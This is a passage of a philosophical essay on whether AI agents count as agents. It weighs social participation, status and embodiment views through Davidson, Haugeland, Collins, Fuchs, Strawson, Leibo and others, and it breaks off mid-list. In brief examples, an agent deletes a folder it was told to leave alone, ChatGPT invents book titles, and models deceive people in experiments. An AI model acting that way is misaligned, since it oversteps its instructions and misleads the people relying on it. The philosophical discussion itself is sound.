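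Lindemann and Matsuzaki (2014) point out in *Constructing the Robot's Position in Time and Space* that phenomenologists have usually assumed that only living human beings can be social actors. Lindemann and Matsuzaki prefer the theory of Helmuth Plessner, a German philosopher and sociologist, because it excludes nothing in advance. On their reading of Plessner, the members of a shared world expect one another to have expectations. For example, someone steps aside in a corridor because she expects that you expect her to. We can then ask a more exact question about the AI agent, which is whether it has expectations about what the developer expects or only produces text that fits. Matsuzaki spent 14 months in robotics laboratories in Europe and Japan, and found the engineers dealing with a more basic problem. Their robots had to calculate from coordinates the position that a person knows simply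 as "here".

### Davidson's triangulation

Davidson's argument, which he called triangulation, is about belief, but on his causal theory it bears on action too. In the summary that James, in *Triangulating Triangulation*, quotes, two or more creatures respond to the same things in the world and also to each other's responses. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, separates two arguments that Davidson made with this idea. One is about error, and with the step from belief to action added, it runs:

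1. Only a creature with beliefs can act.
2. Only a creature with the concept of belief can have beliefs, and this concept includes the idea that a belief can be false.
3. A creature has the idea of a false belief only if its experience gives it some use for the idea.
4. Only communication with someone who shares its language gives it such a use.
5. So only a creature that communicates, or has communicated, can act.

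Davidson's example for premise 2 is a person who believes there is a coin in his pocket, finds the pocket empty, is surprised, and realises he was wrong. To be surprised in this way, Davidson thought, he must distinguish how things are from how he took them to be. Talking to others gives us constant practice in this, because we often can't make sense of what people say unless we suppose they are mistaken about something. Davidson compares a creature without language to a man bolted to the ground, who can't work out how far away things are because he can't see them from a second place.

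Ludwig thinks the argument fails at premise 4. He imagines seeing what he takes to be a man on a hillside, then walking closer and finding only a small withered tree. Men don't turn into trees, so he has to give up one of his beliefs, most obviously the earlier one. Both viewpoints on the same world belong to one person, so the islander could make and correct the same mistake. Davidson's own comparison also allows for this, since a surveyor can triangulate alone by walking from one end of the baseline to the other.

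A second viewpoint also needn't come through language. If a dog barks up a tree after the squirrel has gone elsewhere, we have no better explanation than that the dog falsely believes the squirrel is up there. Davidson doubted that dogs have enough connected concepts for such beliefs. Ludwig replies that this shows only that our words are too fine-grained to describe what the dog thinks. The example also casts doubt on premise 2, because the dog could be wrong about the squirrel without having any concept of belief.

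Davidson's other argument is about why a thought counts as being about a cow rather than about something else that caused it. The cow helps cause the thought by reflecting light, but events at the thinker's eyes are also causes, and so are the cow's parents. Davidson says that if we look at one creature alone, nothing singles out one of these causes as the thing it is thinking about. When two creatures respond alike and notice each other's responses, we can trace both responses back to the point where their causes meet, which is the cow.

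Ludwig objects that two creatures' responses have many causes in common. If two people watching the television news exclaim at the same moment, the light from the screen caused both exclamations, but so did the signal, the events in the studio, and the reported event on the other side of the world. Adding a second person rules out causes that affect only one of them, such as events in one person's eyes. But many shared causes remain, and the cow's parents are still among them. So if one creature's responses can't determine what it is thinking about, adding another creature doesn't help much.

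The AI agent fits Davidson's triangle fairly well. When a test fails, the developer and the AI agent both respond to the failure and to what the other writes about it. But Davidson held that communication also requires each party to be aware that they share thoughts and a world. Whether an AI agent has that awareness is itself in dispute, so we can't use triangulation to find out whether it has beliefs.

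If the argument succeeded, it would support the developmental version, since its conclusion covers anyone who has communicated in the past. But Ludwig argues that whether someone has a concept depends on what she can do now, whatever her history. If so, even with its other premises in place, the argument would show only that a thinker needs the capacity for language. The islander might have that capacity without ever having met anyone to talk to.

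### Rules and something at stake

Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to add two. The pupil correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. When told that he has made a mistake, he says he was going on in the same way. His earlier answers are consistent with this claim because they fit countless rules, including one that says to add two up to 1000 and four after that. What seems right to the pupil can't settle the matter either, because then there would be no difference between following the rule and thinking that he was following it.

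On Saul Kripke's well-known 1982 reading of Wittgenstein, the community determines whether an answer is right. A pupil's answer to an addition problem is wrong because the people who taught him to add wouldn't accept it. Davidson took a similar lesson from Wittgenstein. He wrote, as Ludwig notes, that without a second person there is no basis for judging a reaction wrong, and therefore none for judging it right.

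John Haugeland, an American philosopher who wrote about both Heidegger and AI, thought that a rule-follower must also have something at stake. His complaint about computers was that they don't give a damn. With his addition, the argument is:

1. To act is to do something that one can get right or wrong.
2. One can get something right or wrong only by a standard that doesn't depend on how it seems to oneself.
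3. Only the practice of a community provides such a standard.
4. A creature follows a standard, and doesn't merely conform to it, only if getting it right matters to the creature.
5. So an agent must belong to a community and have something at stake.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Suppose the islander scratches a mark on a rock every morning and eats one nut a day from her supply. One day she checks the marks against the nuts and finds one mark too many. She seems to have found a mistake without anyone else pointing it out. A follower of Kripke can reply that she is only comparing her own impressions with each other. But a community is in much the same position. If whatever everyone accepts is right by definition, the whole community can't be wrong, just as the lone pupil couldn't be wrong when judged only by his own standard.

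Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, describes how Haugeland tried to show that neither biological nor social norms can provide a foundation for telling the truth. His biological example is a bird that has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of them are poisonous. If it avoids a harmless yellow one, it has done what it evolved to do, so we have no grounds for saying that it mistook the butterfly for a poisonous one. Social norms fail because a whole community can follow its customs perfectly and still believe something false.

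Haugeland's own solution was commitment to a practice whose standards the world can violate. His standard example was chess. A player needs ordinary skills, such as recognising a rook, and also the skill of recognising whether what happens on the board is legal. If she sees a rook move diagonally, she has to look again, have the move taken back or, in the end, admit that they aren't playing chess. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* argues that this account remains too close to convention, and that Haugeland fails to reach the robust objectivity he was after because he doesn't treat the two kinds of skill as equals.

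This argument raises opposite doubts about the dog and the AI agent. A dog has plenty at stake, since it can go hungry or lose its owner's affection. But when it jumps off the sofa at the sound of footsteps, it may only be avoiding a scolding rather than following a rule. The AI agent can state the rule, apply it to new cases and say where it went wrong, but it is hard to point to anything it stands to lose. Developers adjust a model during training when its answers are poor, but that is a loss to the model only if it minds, which Haugeland denied.

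Part of Haugeland's case against AI was empirical. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview in Eurozine, he says that early AI systems failed, and that their inability to deal with perception and sophisticated skills was especially telling. Much of that criticism no longer applies to newer systems. But their skill doesn't meet his demand for commitment, because a system could be extremely skilful and still not care.

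Kripke's reading of the argument would support something close to the continuing version, because the standard exists only while there is a community to apply it. But Kripke allowed that we can count even a solitary person as a rule-follower if what he does meets our own criteria. Haugeland's idea of commitment fits the self-governance version better. The bird that avoids yellow butterflies does something, whether or not it can be mistaken, but only someone who could give up a practice and chooses to stand by it has made its norms her own.

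### Actions that only insiders can perform

In *The Shape of Actions* (1999), the sociologist of science Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish two kinds of action, using the examples of swinging a golf club and writing a love letter. Golfers try to reproduce the same swing each time. Collins and Kusch call actions like this mimeomorphic, and think a machine can copy some of them by copying the behaviour. But a lover who sent the same letter every week, or to two different people, would not be writing love letters properly. Collins and Kusch call actions like this polimorphic, because the right behaviour varies with the social context. Greetings are also polimorphic, since the same "good morning" can be friendly at nine and sarcastic at noon.

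Their argument has four steps:

1. Performing a polimorphic action correctly means varying one's behaviour as the social context requires.
2. Nobody can write down all the right variations in advance, so the performer has to understand the context.
3. Only growing up or living in a society provides that understanding.
4. So only people who have lived in the society can perform its polimorphic actions.

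The conclusion is narrower than the social participation condition, because mimeomorphic actions are actions too. The islander can't write a love letter, but she can knock down fruit by swinging a stick the same way each time. The dog has learned from living in a household to vary a few actions with its company, such as how roughly it plays with a child. For actions that vary in this way, the argument supports the developmental version. It also gives some support to the continuing version, since customs change and the sailor would come home with manners twenty years out of date. It doesn't show that the sailor has stopped acting or that the islander never began.

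Collins and Kusch also hold that machines can't act at all and can only mimic mimeomorphic actions. *Ways of going on*, which applies the same theory to medical practice, cautions that some mimeomorphic actions are too complicated for any machine to copy, and that we shouldn't confuse this difficulty with the need for socialisation. A robot's inability to tie a surgical knot, for example, may be an engineering problem rather than a sociological one.

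Language models have made premise 3 hard to defend. They write letters that vary with the recipient, the occasion and the state of the relationship, though nobody gave them a list of variations. Collins has changed his argument, and in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024) he says that older AI failed because programmers tried to describe social life from outside and reduce it to rules. He grants that newer systems go through something much closer to human socialisation, since they are embedded in human language and can keep up as it changes.

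Collins now argues that language models lack primary socialisation, the early years in a family in which children acquire their first language and a basic moral sense, including the difference between truth and lies. Developers try to add the moral sense by correcting a model after it has been trained on language. Collins thinks this explains why models make things up so fluently. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six of his books. One had a mistake in the title and the wrong date, one didn't seem to exist, and two were altered versions of other people's titles.

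His example is weak evidence for such a large conclusion. It shows that the model stated falsehoods confidently, but a badly brought-up person can still know what truth is, and people with a good upbringing also misremember titles. Error rates also differ between models, although none of them has had a childhood. Collins does accept that future systems might acquire an equivalent of primary socialisation if they learn to understand speech and recognise objects well enough. Observation can partly settle whether a machine can pass as a member of a group, so a test that Collins and Thorne published in 2026 belongs with the evidence on how AI systems behave.

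### Is training on human text a way of taking part?

Collins's earlier work gives defenders of AI a stronger argument than he may want. He and his colleagues have long held that people can acquire most of a group's understanding by talking with its members, without doing what the members do. They call this interactional expertise. A sociologist who spends years talking to physicists may answer questions so well that physicists can't tell him from a colleague. Collins writes that "language contains practice", at least in some senses. If so, a system trained on an enormous amount of human language might have taken in a good deal of human practice.

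The media theorist Shane Denson draws on Davidson to reach a related conclusion. In *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, he responds to the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi, who thinks that a language model builds a self-enclosed world of its own. Denson argues that the model's words belong to the one world there is, because we couldn't recognise its output as language unless we could interpret most of it as being about things we also talk about. We can recognise even its mistakes only against this general agreement. A false statement about Collins's books, for example, is a mistake because it is about those books.

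Denson's argument better supports the claim that the model's words have meaning than the claim that the model is a participant that means something by them. He sees some truth in the idea that the output rests on the beliefs of the many people who wrote the training text. But training turns their words into numbers and recombines them so thoroughly that no writer's belief passes intact into a new sentence. He also thinks we can interpret the sentences without supposing that the model believes them.

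Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, calls language models "linguistic enactors". They join in human sense-making by responding in dialogue, though they lack people's bodily contact with the world. He describes their training text as socially sedimented, meaning that it carries human purposes, experiences and prejudices. But he regards the models as part of extended human agency, not as autonomous moral subjects.

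A model's first training on text is one-sided. It is like secretly reading every letter in a village for fifty years. The reader would know the village's quarrels, jokes and manners, and could forge a convincing letter from the postmaster, but she wouldn't have taken part in village life, because nobody ever answered her or expected anything of her. The later stages of training, in which people judge the model's answers, are a little more like an upbringing, and an AI agent at work gets replies that change what it does next. The training text is therefore better evidence that the agent has inherited a shared background than that it shares one with anybody. Whether the agent takes part in a social world depends on the exchanges it has after this first training.

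### Fuchs on understanding someone

Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher, denies that those exchanges are communication. *Understanding Sophia?* (Fuchs, 2022) is named after a humanoid robot that makes eye contact, displays about 60 emotional signals and has joked about the English weather on television. When Sophia says in a tender voice that something makes her happy, people feel a response they have to resist, because in Fuchs's view no one is there to be happy.

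Fuchs begins by distinguishing understanding something from understanding someone. We can understand Sophia's words as we understand an instruction manual. To understand someone, we must take their words as expressing what they think, feel or intend. When a friend asks you for a hammer, you know what a hammer is, but you also grasp that he wants it and is speaking to you. He is also aware of you as someone who can understand him. Fuchs thinks this mutual awareness makes a "we" possible and presupposes subjectivity on both sides.

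Alan Turing answered people who require subjectivity by arguing that we can't observe it in other human beings either, so if we credit them with thought because of what they say, we should do the same for a machine. Fuchs objects that we don't infer that other people have experiences, but see them from the start as fellow participants in a form of life, who were born as we were, need air, food, warmth and sleep, and will die. He calls this shared life "conviviality". He includes higher animals in it because their expressions of emotion and striving are enough like ours, but excludes robots, however well they talk.

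Some of the examples Fuchs used to support his argument are out of date. He wrote that AI systems fail on questions such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York, which current models answer easily. These failures matter little to his case, because he assumed for the sake of argument that a machine would one day pass Turing's test.

If he is right, exchanging messages isn't enough for social participation. There must be someone on each side, and each must be able to take the other as someone. All four arguments would then require more of an agent. For example, the AI agent that discusses a failed test with a developer would no longer be triangulating with her, because only one of them would be communicating. The dog does well by this standard. Surprisingly, so does the islander, who has never communicated with anyone. She belongs to the shared form of life because she was born,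 gets hungry and will die.

Conviviality therefore shows only who could take part in a social world, which is different from taking part. It can't by itself support any of the three versions, because we need one of the other arguments to show that an agent must take part. Perhaps people do presuppose subjectivity only in living things, but they could be mistaken about a new kind of thing, since how we perceive others can differ from what they are. Fuchs recognises this problem and addresses it with a further argument that only a living organism can have experiences. Without that argument, his account of understanding describes our attitudes to machines more than the machines themselves.

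### Conversation and degrees of social agency

Syed AbuMusab requires much less in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, where he argues that a chatbot is a social agent because it can hold a conversation. It has to give relevant and coherent answers, keep doing so for a reasonable time as the dialogue takes unforeseen turns, and succeed reasonably often, perhaps 70% of the time or more. He doesn't require beliefs, feelings or intentions.

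A good conversationalist must also notice what people leave unsaid. If John asks Jane whether she is coming to the party and she says she has to babysit, John understands that she isn't coming. AbuMusab cites a study by Ruis and colleagues in which GPT-4 correctly interpreted 84% of such exchanges, close to the human range of 86% to 92%. Most other models of the time did little better than chance.

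AbuMusab assumes that AI systems are agents and asks whether they are also social agents, so his argument can't show that being social makes them agents. It is still relevant to the participation condition. If conversation is enough to take part in a social world, an AI agent that discusses its work with a developer already meets the condition. A defender of the condition would have to say what more is needed. Fuchs would say subjectivity, and Haugeland would say that the AI agent must care.

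In *Social Agency for Artifacts*, John Symons and AbuMusab (2024) also argue that social agency comes in degrees and has several dimensions. They take three conditions for agency from work on very simple organisms. An agent must be distinguishable from its surroundings, itself influence its relation to them, and regulate what it does by some norm. A gliding bird, unlike a drifting cloud, meets these conditions because it adjusts its flight. Symons and AbuMusab think that a chatbot meets them in conversation because it is a distinct party to the exchange, shapes what comes next, and follows rules, such as the 23 that developers gave the chatbot Sparrow.

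The last of these is the weakest, because a system can conform to a rule without following it, as a thermostat conforms to its setting. Symons and AbuMusab give a better example, a driver who has to make way for an ambulance. In Lisbon, pedestrians may expect a car to come up onto the pavement, while in San Francisco the same manoeuvre may alarm them. A car that adjusted to each city would have more social agency than one that drove the same way in both. They thought the self-driving cars of the time had little social agency or none, though they did well on a motorway.

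Their approach makes it harder to state the participation condition as a yes-or-no test. If participation is a matter of degree, then either agency is too, or someone has to set a threshold for participation. The dog joins in play, affection and household routines without being able to discuss them, while the AI agent can discuss them all but joins in few. Symons and AbuMusab add that chatbots generally have no real place in human hierarchies, even when they play the part of an assistant. The islander has virtually no social agency, yet she does more for herself than either the dog or the AI agent.

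AbuMusab argues, however, that the ability to converse makes a chatbot a social agent only where people treat their exchanges with it as conversations. Both conditions are necessary, since talking to a chair doesn't make it a conversationalist when it can't answer. He compares social agency with money. A piece of paper is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it, but printing makes it a dollar only because people accept that rule. If everyone regarded a chatbot as a search engine with a friendlier display, AbuMusab says, it would be one, even if it gave exactly the same answers.

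## The view that agency is a status granted by others

AbuMusab makes social agency depend partly on what a chatbot can do and partly on how people treat it. On the status view, something is an agent solely because a community treats it as one, whatever is going on inside it.

Someone who holds the status view looks at how people treat the system, including whether they ask it for reasons, blame it when something breaks and let its decisions stand. The social participation condition instead requires looking at the system itself, to see whether it grasps the household's rules or can answer a developer's objection. The results can differ. A stray dog that has learned which butcher will feed it takes some part in the life of a street, even though nobody there grants it any standing. A newly registered company can own property and owe money, though it has no staff yet and takes part in nothing.

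### Resentment and management

Much of the case for treating agency as a status granted by others goes back to Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*. Strawson points out that a man who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as one who does it out of contempt, but you resent only the contempt. Resentment and gratitude respond to the good or ill will that people show us. When we are open to such feelings about someone, we take what Strawson calls the participant attitude. In the objective attitude, by contrast, we see a person as something to manage, cure or train.

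People move between the two attitudes for familiar reasons. If the man didn't see your hand, or somebody pushed him, you stop resenting what he did but still regard him as someone who could have wronged you. Other explanations change how you see the man himself. The Open University's teaching notes on the essay divide these into cases where someone is temporarily not fully responsible and cases where he isn't responsible because of who or how he is, such as a child or an addict. The objective attitude is appropriate in the second kind of case.

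Strawson used this to answer the many philosophers who thought we couldn't justify blaming anyone without first showing that determinism was false. He argued that even if determinism were true, it wouldn't mean that everybody is ignorant, pushed or deranged, so it gives us none of the reasons that actually make us stop resenting people.

We can likewise ask whether resentment and gratitude have any place in our dealings with an AI agent, instead of asking whether it has a will. Suppose an agent deletes a folder that a developer told it to leave alone. She may well swear at it, but what she does next matters more. She is treating it as a participant if she demands an explanation and expects the answer to mean something, but she is managing it if she just restricts its permissions and moves on.

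Strawson's account doesn't by itself establish the status view of agency, because it is about responsibility. A father may decide that his toddler needs a nap rather than a telling-off for throwing a cup, without doubting that the toddler threw it. Strawson also thinks attitudes such as resentment can be out of place, and if resenting a toddler is out of place, that is presumably because of something about toddlers. So one can accept everything he says about resentment and still think that it responds to capacities people have regardless of how others regard them.

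McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist as well as a pragmatist. If the effects of holding one another responsible help to justify the practice, we should ask what blaming a machine would achieve. Blame can lead a person to apologise and do better. It might have a similar effect on an AI agent that keeps notes from one task to the next, but changing the agent's settings might too.

### A licence to act

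The status view proper comes from sociology. Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski (2024), in *The Matrix of AI Agency*, define agency as a "socially granted license to issue actions", which an entity acquires in social practices and which others continue to monitor. If a trainee pharmacist hands over the wrong tablets, her supervisor has to answer for it. Once she qualified, she would have to answer for the same mistake herself, even if nothing about her except her status had changed.

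Their matrix sorts entities by two criteria, the abilities that people attribute to them and their power relative to others in a social network. A chatbot rates highly on the first criterion among people who think it understands them, even if it understands nothing. The second criterion concerns which entities have to take which others into account.

The two can vary separately. Loan applicants rarely suppose that a bank's credit-scoring program wants or understands anything, but they put off moving house because it might lower their score. A lonely man may credit a companion chatbot with moods and loyalty, while nobody else has to take any notice of it. A thermostat has little of either, and a judge has plenty of both. An AI agent could fall almost anywhere in the matrix. One team may be convinced that it plans and understands but let it do nothing without someone's approval, while another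 may think of it as autocomplete and give it full access to the company's servers.

That makes the matrix useful for the empirical studies that Anicker and colleagues want it to guide. A researcher could follow the same program through several offices and record how its standing changed, without settling whether it has beliefs. The matrix is less useful for deciding whether the second team is being reckless, since that depends on what the program can actually do.

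Anicker (2023), in *Sozialisierte Maschinen* ("socialised machines"), had already suggested why a society might let machines into roles that used to need people. Law, science and the economy run on general rules, but no rule can specify how to apply itself. Wittgenstein illustrates this with a pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and, after 1000, writes 1004, believing he is following the rule. Someone with a trained sense of what is appropriate therefore has to decide how a rule applies. Anicker argues that AI systems can absorb some of this tacit knowledge and stand in for the people who had it. He thinks the important question for a sociologist is how computers become part of the processes that keep a society going, not whether they think as humans do.

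Unlike the licence theory, Bruno Latour's better-known sociological view makes agency depend on a thing's effects, even if nobody gives the thing a thought. Latour counts as an actor "any thing that does modify a state of affairs by making a difference" (quoted in Schrape 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Social Action*). His example was the automatic door closer, which put porters out of work and made everybody else get through the doorway in time. Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, whose work Schrape also describes, don't make agency depend on a licence either. They distinguish three levels: changing something, being able to act differently, and controlling and explaining what one does in terms of intentions. They think machines could in principle operate on all three, and leave it to observation to find out when they do.

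### Talk of agency and the question of blame

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, turn the sociologists' question on AI researchers themselves. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "AI agent" and "language agent", read the most cited works, and followed citations in both directions. From these they picked a small number of definitions that they considered exemplary. Then they used a grid to check what each definition included. Its two main groups of features come from the linguistic anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman:

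- Flexibility covers control over one's behaviour, the capacity to design it to accomplish something, and the capacity to foresee how others will react.
- Accountability covers evaluation (others praise or blame the behaviour and can ask for reasons), entitlement to act, and obligation to act.

The six definitions from 1993 to 1997 all include control and design, but five include nothing else on the grid. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which would include the thermostat. The sixth definition is by Cristiano Castelfranchi, who worked on systems of many interacting agents. It also includes the ability to anticipate others and a form of obligation, since he expected an agent that had benefited from another's action to return the favour.

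Researchers in the 1990s knew that agency could be treated as a status granted by others. Jeffrey Bradshaw's 1997 introduction to software agents described an "ascriptive" approach, in which one person may consider a system an intelligent agent while someone else doesn't consider it an agent at all. He observed that many researchers preferred to define agents by listing their attributes.

We can't tell from six hand-picked definitions how common this was. Timaite and Castelle's charge that the definitions are incoherent also assumes that accountability is fundamental to agency, which a defender of the capacities view denies. An engineer who wanted a program to sort her email had no obvious reason to mention praise and blame. But the vocabulary of agency now appears in product launches and policy papers, where it is much harder to leave out who answers for a failure.

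Timaite and Castelle find that researchers have more recently treated agency as a quantity. In 2023, Alan Chan and colleagues wrote of systems with "increasing agency" without defining agency directly, and an OpenAI white paper from the same year instead used the word "agenticness" for a property that might be helpful to society. Timaite and Castelle agree with the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who denied that agency can be measured. They extend this objection to Symons and AbuMusab, who still treat social agency as something a system has.

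Timaite and Castelle worry that if agency grows inside a model, a model with enough agency will seem to be at fault when something goes wrong, and people may lose sight of the company that built and sold it. They think companies have an incentive to encourage this. They also warn of "agency washing", in which AI agents become legal persons and companies leave them with the liability.

Timaite and Castelle's charge is about incentives, and they don't document a company that has escaped blame by calling its system an agent. One of their own examples points the other way. In 2021 Zachary Kenton and colleagues called language models agents, but traced the harm these models might do to designers who had specified the wrong thing. Timaite and Castelle respond that it is then unclear what makes the model an agent. That seems too quick, because an employer can be liable for what an employee does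 even though the employee is the one who acted. Calling a system an agent doesn't have to take blame away from its maker, though the maker's lawyers could use the label to argue that it does.

Timaite and Castelle would rather have regulators decide which systems count as agents. They quote Anicker and colleagues' remark that "not all entities can grant agency", which implies that a company can't make its product an agent by announcing an "agentic era", as Google's 2024 announcement did. Their example of working licensing is California, which granted permission for driverless cars and later revoked it. However, the companies running the cars held the permits, so the case shows a state licensing operators without holding the cars themselves accountable.

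Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users of AI agents whether they would blame an agent for a failure, whether they think it can really answer for what it did, and whether they would give it a present and expect something in return. In 2025 they thought these questions still sounded absurd, partly because models couldn't go on learning after training, which made blame pointless. That reason is weaker for an agent that stores what it has been told and consults it later.

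### Standing without a mind

Tollon argues in *Artificial Systems* that we ascribe agency rather than discover it in the world, and that when we ascribe it, we are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. He concludes that we should ask what reasons we have for wanting artificial systems to count as agents, and how to fit them into our lives. He thinks this connects the theory of action with the debate about responsibility gaps, which are cases where there may be nobody it is clearly right to blame, such as the deaths from autonomous weapons that Zárdai discusses.

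People also ask whether something is an agent for reasons other than assigning responsibility. A developer deciding whether to leave an AI agent running overnight wants to know what it will pursue and how it will deal with obstacles. She already knows who will be responsible for the result. And a three-year-old who knocks over a plate in a gift shop did break it, though nobody holds the child responsible. Tollon may be right about why the question matters to a court or a regulator, but it doesn't follow that agency consists in responsibility.

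*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of obligations, made up of those an entity has to others (its responsibilities) and those others have to it (its rights). This approach is modelled on Edella Schlager and Elinor Ostrom's work on property, which showed that communities split ownership into parts, so that someone may use a piece of land but not sell it. A community could split personhood in the same way and give an AI system what the paper calls "sanctionability without suffrage". The system would also need an address, meaning a fixed way to identify it and make it face consequences. People have bodies and identity papers, companies have registered offices, and an AI agent might have an entry in a registry or a cryptographic identity.

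Leibo and colleagues take their precedent for sanctions from the law of the sea. Suppose a ship wrecks a pier, and the ship's owner lives abroad behind a string of shell companies. The pier's owner can sue the ship itself. The authorities arrest it, and if nobody comes to court to defend it and settle the claim, the court can have the ship or its cargo sold to pay for the damage. Nobody has to believe that the ship is conscious or meant any harm. Leibo and colleagues imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it did harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software.

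The ship shows that a legal system can hold something without a mind liable for damage. It is a poorer example of an agent, because the crew steered it into the pier. The procedure also depends on a ship being valuable, being in only one harbour at a time, and usually having an owner who wants it back. Software is easy to copy, and nobody would feel the loss of an ownerless program. Seizing the program's funds would compensate the victim, but would deter the program only if it took the risk of seizure into account.

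Leibo and colleagues' example for rights is the Whanganui River, which became a legal person in New Zealand in 2017. The law recognises it as a living whole and an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have guardianship duties towards it. None of this requires anyone to think that the river makes decisions, so a community can make something a person without making it an agent. An argument that it would be useful to give AI systems some form of personhood therefore doesn't settle whether they act.

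In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) distinguishes some meanings of standing. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, and labels the eight resulting combinations conventional, contested or controversial. An AI system could then be an individual, non-human legal agent without being a moral one. For example, a country could let people sue an AI agent while everyone still took what Strawson calls the objective attitude towards it.

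### Can a community be wrong about who is an agent?

If being an agent is just having a status that others grant, a community can't be wrong about who is an agent, just as it can't be wrong about what it uses as money. That is hard to accept given whom communities have excluded. Schrape quotes a passage defending slavery in which Aristotle speculated that masters would need no slaves if every tool could do its work on command. Aristotle pictures the slave as doing what a good enough tool would do. On a strict status view, a city that really treated people as tools would have made them tools, and they would have no grounds for saying that the city had overlooked something.

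In 1859 a federal court in Virginia tried an enslaved woman named Amy for stealing a letter from the mail. Her lawyer argued that the statute applied only to persons and that she was property. The prosecutor replied that the judges could see she was a person by looking at her. Chief Justice Roger Taney, who had written in the *Dred Scott* decision two years earlier that Black Americans could not be citizens, ruled that she was a person whom the law could punish.

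A defender of the status view can argue that slaveholders treated enslaved people as agents rather than tools, since they gave them orders, punished disobedience and feared revolt. They also refused them rights, so in Leibo and colleagues' terms the bundle contained many responsibilities and almost nothing else. This is true, so slavery isn't a clear example of a community denying agency. But this defence makes the agency of enslaved people depend on how their owners treated them. If the owners had stopped blaming them and managed them exactly as they managed oxen, enslaved people would still have planned their escapes.

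Another reply is that the owners weren't the only community. Enslaved people made promises to one another, quarrelled and held each other to account, so they had standing among themselves whatever the law said. This reply implies that a thing can be an agent for some people and not for others. Timaite and Castelle accept this for language models, which they say are agents only for the researchers who ascribe the relevant qualities to them. But the view then can't account for some real disagreements. People who put Claude on a byline and people who would remove it would each be reporting their own group's custom, and neither side thinks that is all it is doing. The view has even more trouble with the woman who grew up alone on an island, since no group has ever granted her standing. We could grant it ourselves, as Kripke allowed that we can count a solitary person as a rule-follower, but she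 was already acting when she cracked nuts, before we had heard of her.

The status theorist's best reply gives up part of the theory. If a man cheats in his eye test, his driving licence is valid, but the authority was mistaken to issue it because he lacks the ability it requires. Anicker and colleagues make attributed abilities one of their two criteria, and attributions can be false. A status theorist can therefore say that communities have often mistakenly withheld standing from people whose abilities were in plain view. This explains the error while keeping the idea of a licence, but it brings back the capacities that the status view was meant to do without, since they now determine who ought to have standing.

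The opposite mistake is to grant standing to something that can't use it. In the Book of Isaiah, a man cuts down a tree, burns half of it to cook his food, carves the rest into a god and begs it to save him. If his neighbours plan their harvest around what they think the carving wants, they attribute abilities to it and it influences what they do. The matrix therefore seems to count it as a fairly powerful agent. That result is acceptable for a sociologist describing how the village works, but finding out whether the carving will save the man requires a different theory.

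Granting standing to an idol isn't always a mistake of this kind. Indian courts treat Hindu deities as legal persons that own property and sue through human representatives. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided the long dispute over the temple site at Ayodhya in favour of a suit in the name of the god Ram, without needing to rule on whether he hears prayers. As with the ship, the legal standing serves a purpose and can be criticised only for serving it badly.

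Timaite and Castelle themselves rely on the idea that ascriptions of agency can be wrong. They discuss experiments in which researchers instruct a language model to pursue a goal that requires deceiving people, and then report that it deceives. They argue that these researchers assume an agent from the start, like the witch-doctors of the Azande in central Africa, who use divination to find the hidden agent behind a misfortune. The criticism has some force where the instructions supply the goal, though it wouldn't apply to a system that misled people without such prompting. But the comparison is a criticism only if the diviner can name someone who did nothing. If agency were purely a matter of ascription, naming someone in the accepted way would be enough to make that person the agent.

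Mistaking a machine for a moral agent matters more when somebody stands to gain from the mistake. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) discusses the related view that society owes care to whatever it perceives as deserving care. The paper concludes that this view probably describes how people now assign moral status to AI systems, but that it is an unacceptable basis for systems with agency in government. People can take a machine for a moral agent because of how somebody designed it, so design choices that make this more likely are themselves moral acts.

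Leibo and colleagues share the concern, and describe how companion chatbots could exploit people's readiness to treat them as persons. As pragmatists, they believe there are no facts about personhood beyond what communities decide, so they can object that the arrangement does harm, but not that these people are mistaken about what a person is. That objection is enough when a chatbot drains a lonely man's savings. It is less satisfying for slavery, which was extremely useful to slaveholders. A pragmatist will want to count the harm to the enslaved, but to do that she has to know that they could be harmed and had purposes for slavery to frustrate, and she can't learn this from the standing their society gave them.

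## The view that autonomy requires a living body

If people can have purposes that their society refuses to recognise, those purposes must come from something other than society. On one view, they come from being alive. A living thing must maintain itself to go on existing, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone thinks. A machine, on this view, has no life of its own to maintain, and taking part in a social world cannot make up for that. Many who hold this view are enactivists, a group of philosophers and cognitive scientists who think that minds arise from a body's activity in its surroundings.

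### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

The standard example is a bacterium in water that has more sugar on one side. The bacterium swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella, and it changes their rotation as the sugar concentration around it rises or falls. This is enough to bring it, on the whole, to where there is more sugar, even though it has no sense of where it is.

Sugar is good for the bacterium because of how a cell keeps itself going. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes this process as a loop. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. These fold and fit together properly only in the right chemical conditions, which the cell maintains by controlling what crosses its membrane. Metabolism also makes the membrane and its transport proteins, so each part of the loop depends on the others. The biologists Humberto Maturana and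 Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis.

A candle flame also lasts only as long as it burns fuel. Jaeger does not count it as alive because, unlike a cell, it does not use energy to build structures, such as enzymes, that steer its chemistry and help to produce one another.

### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from a loose description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment. They draw three conditions from it:

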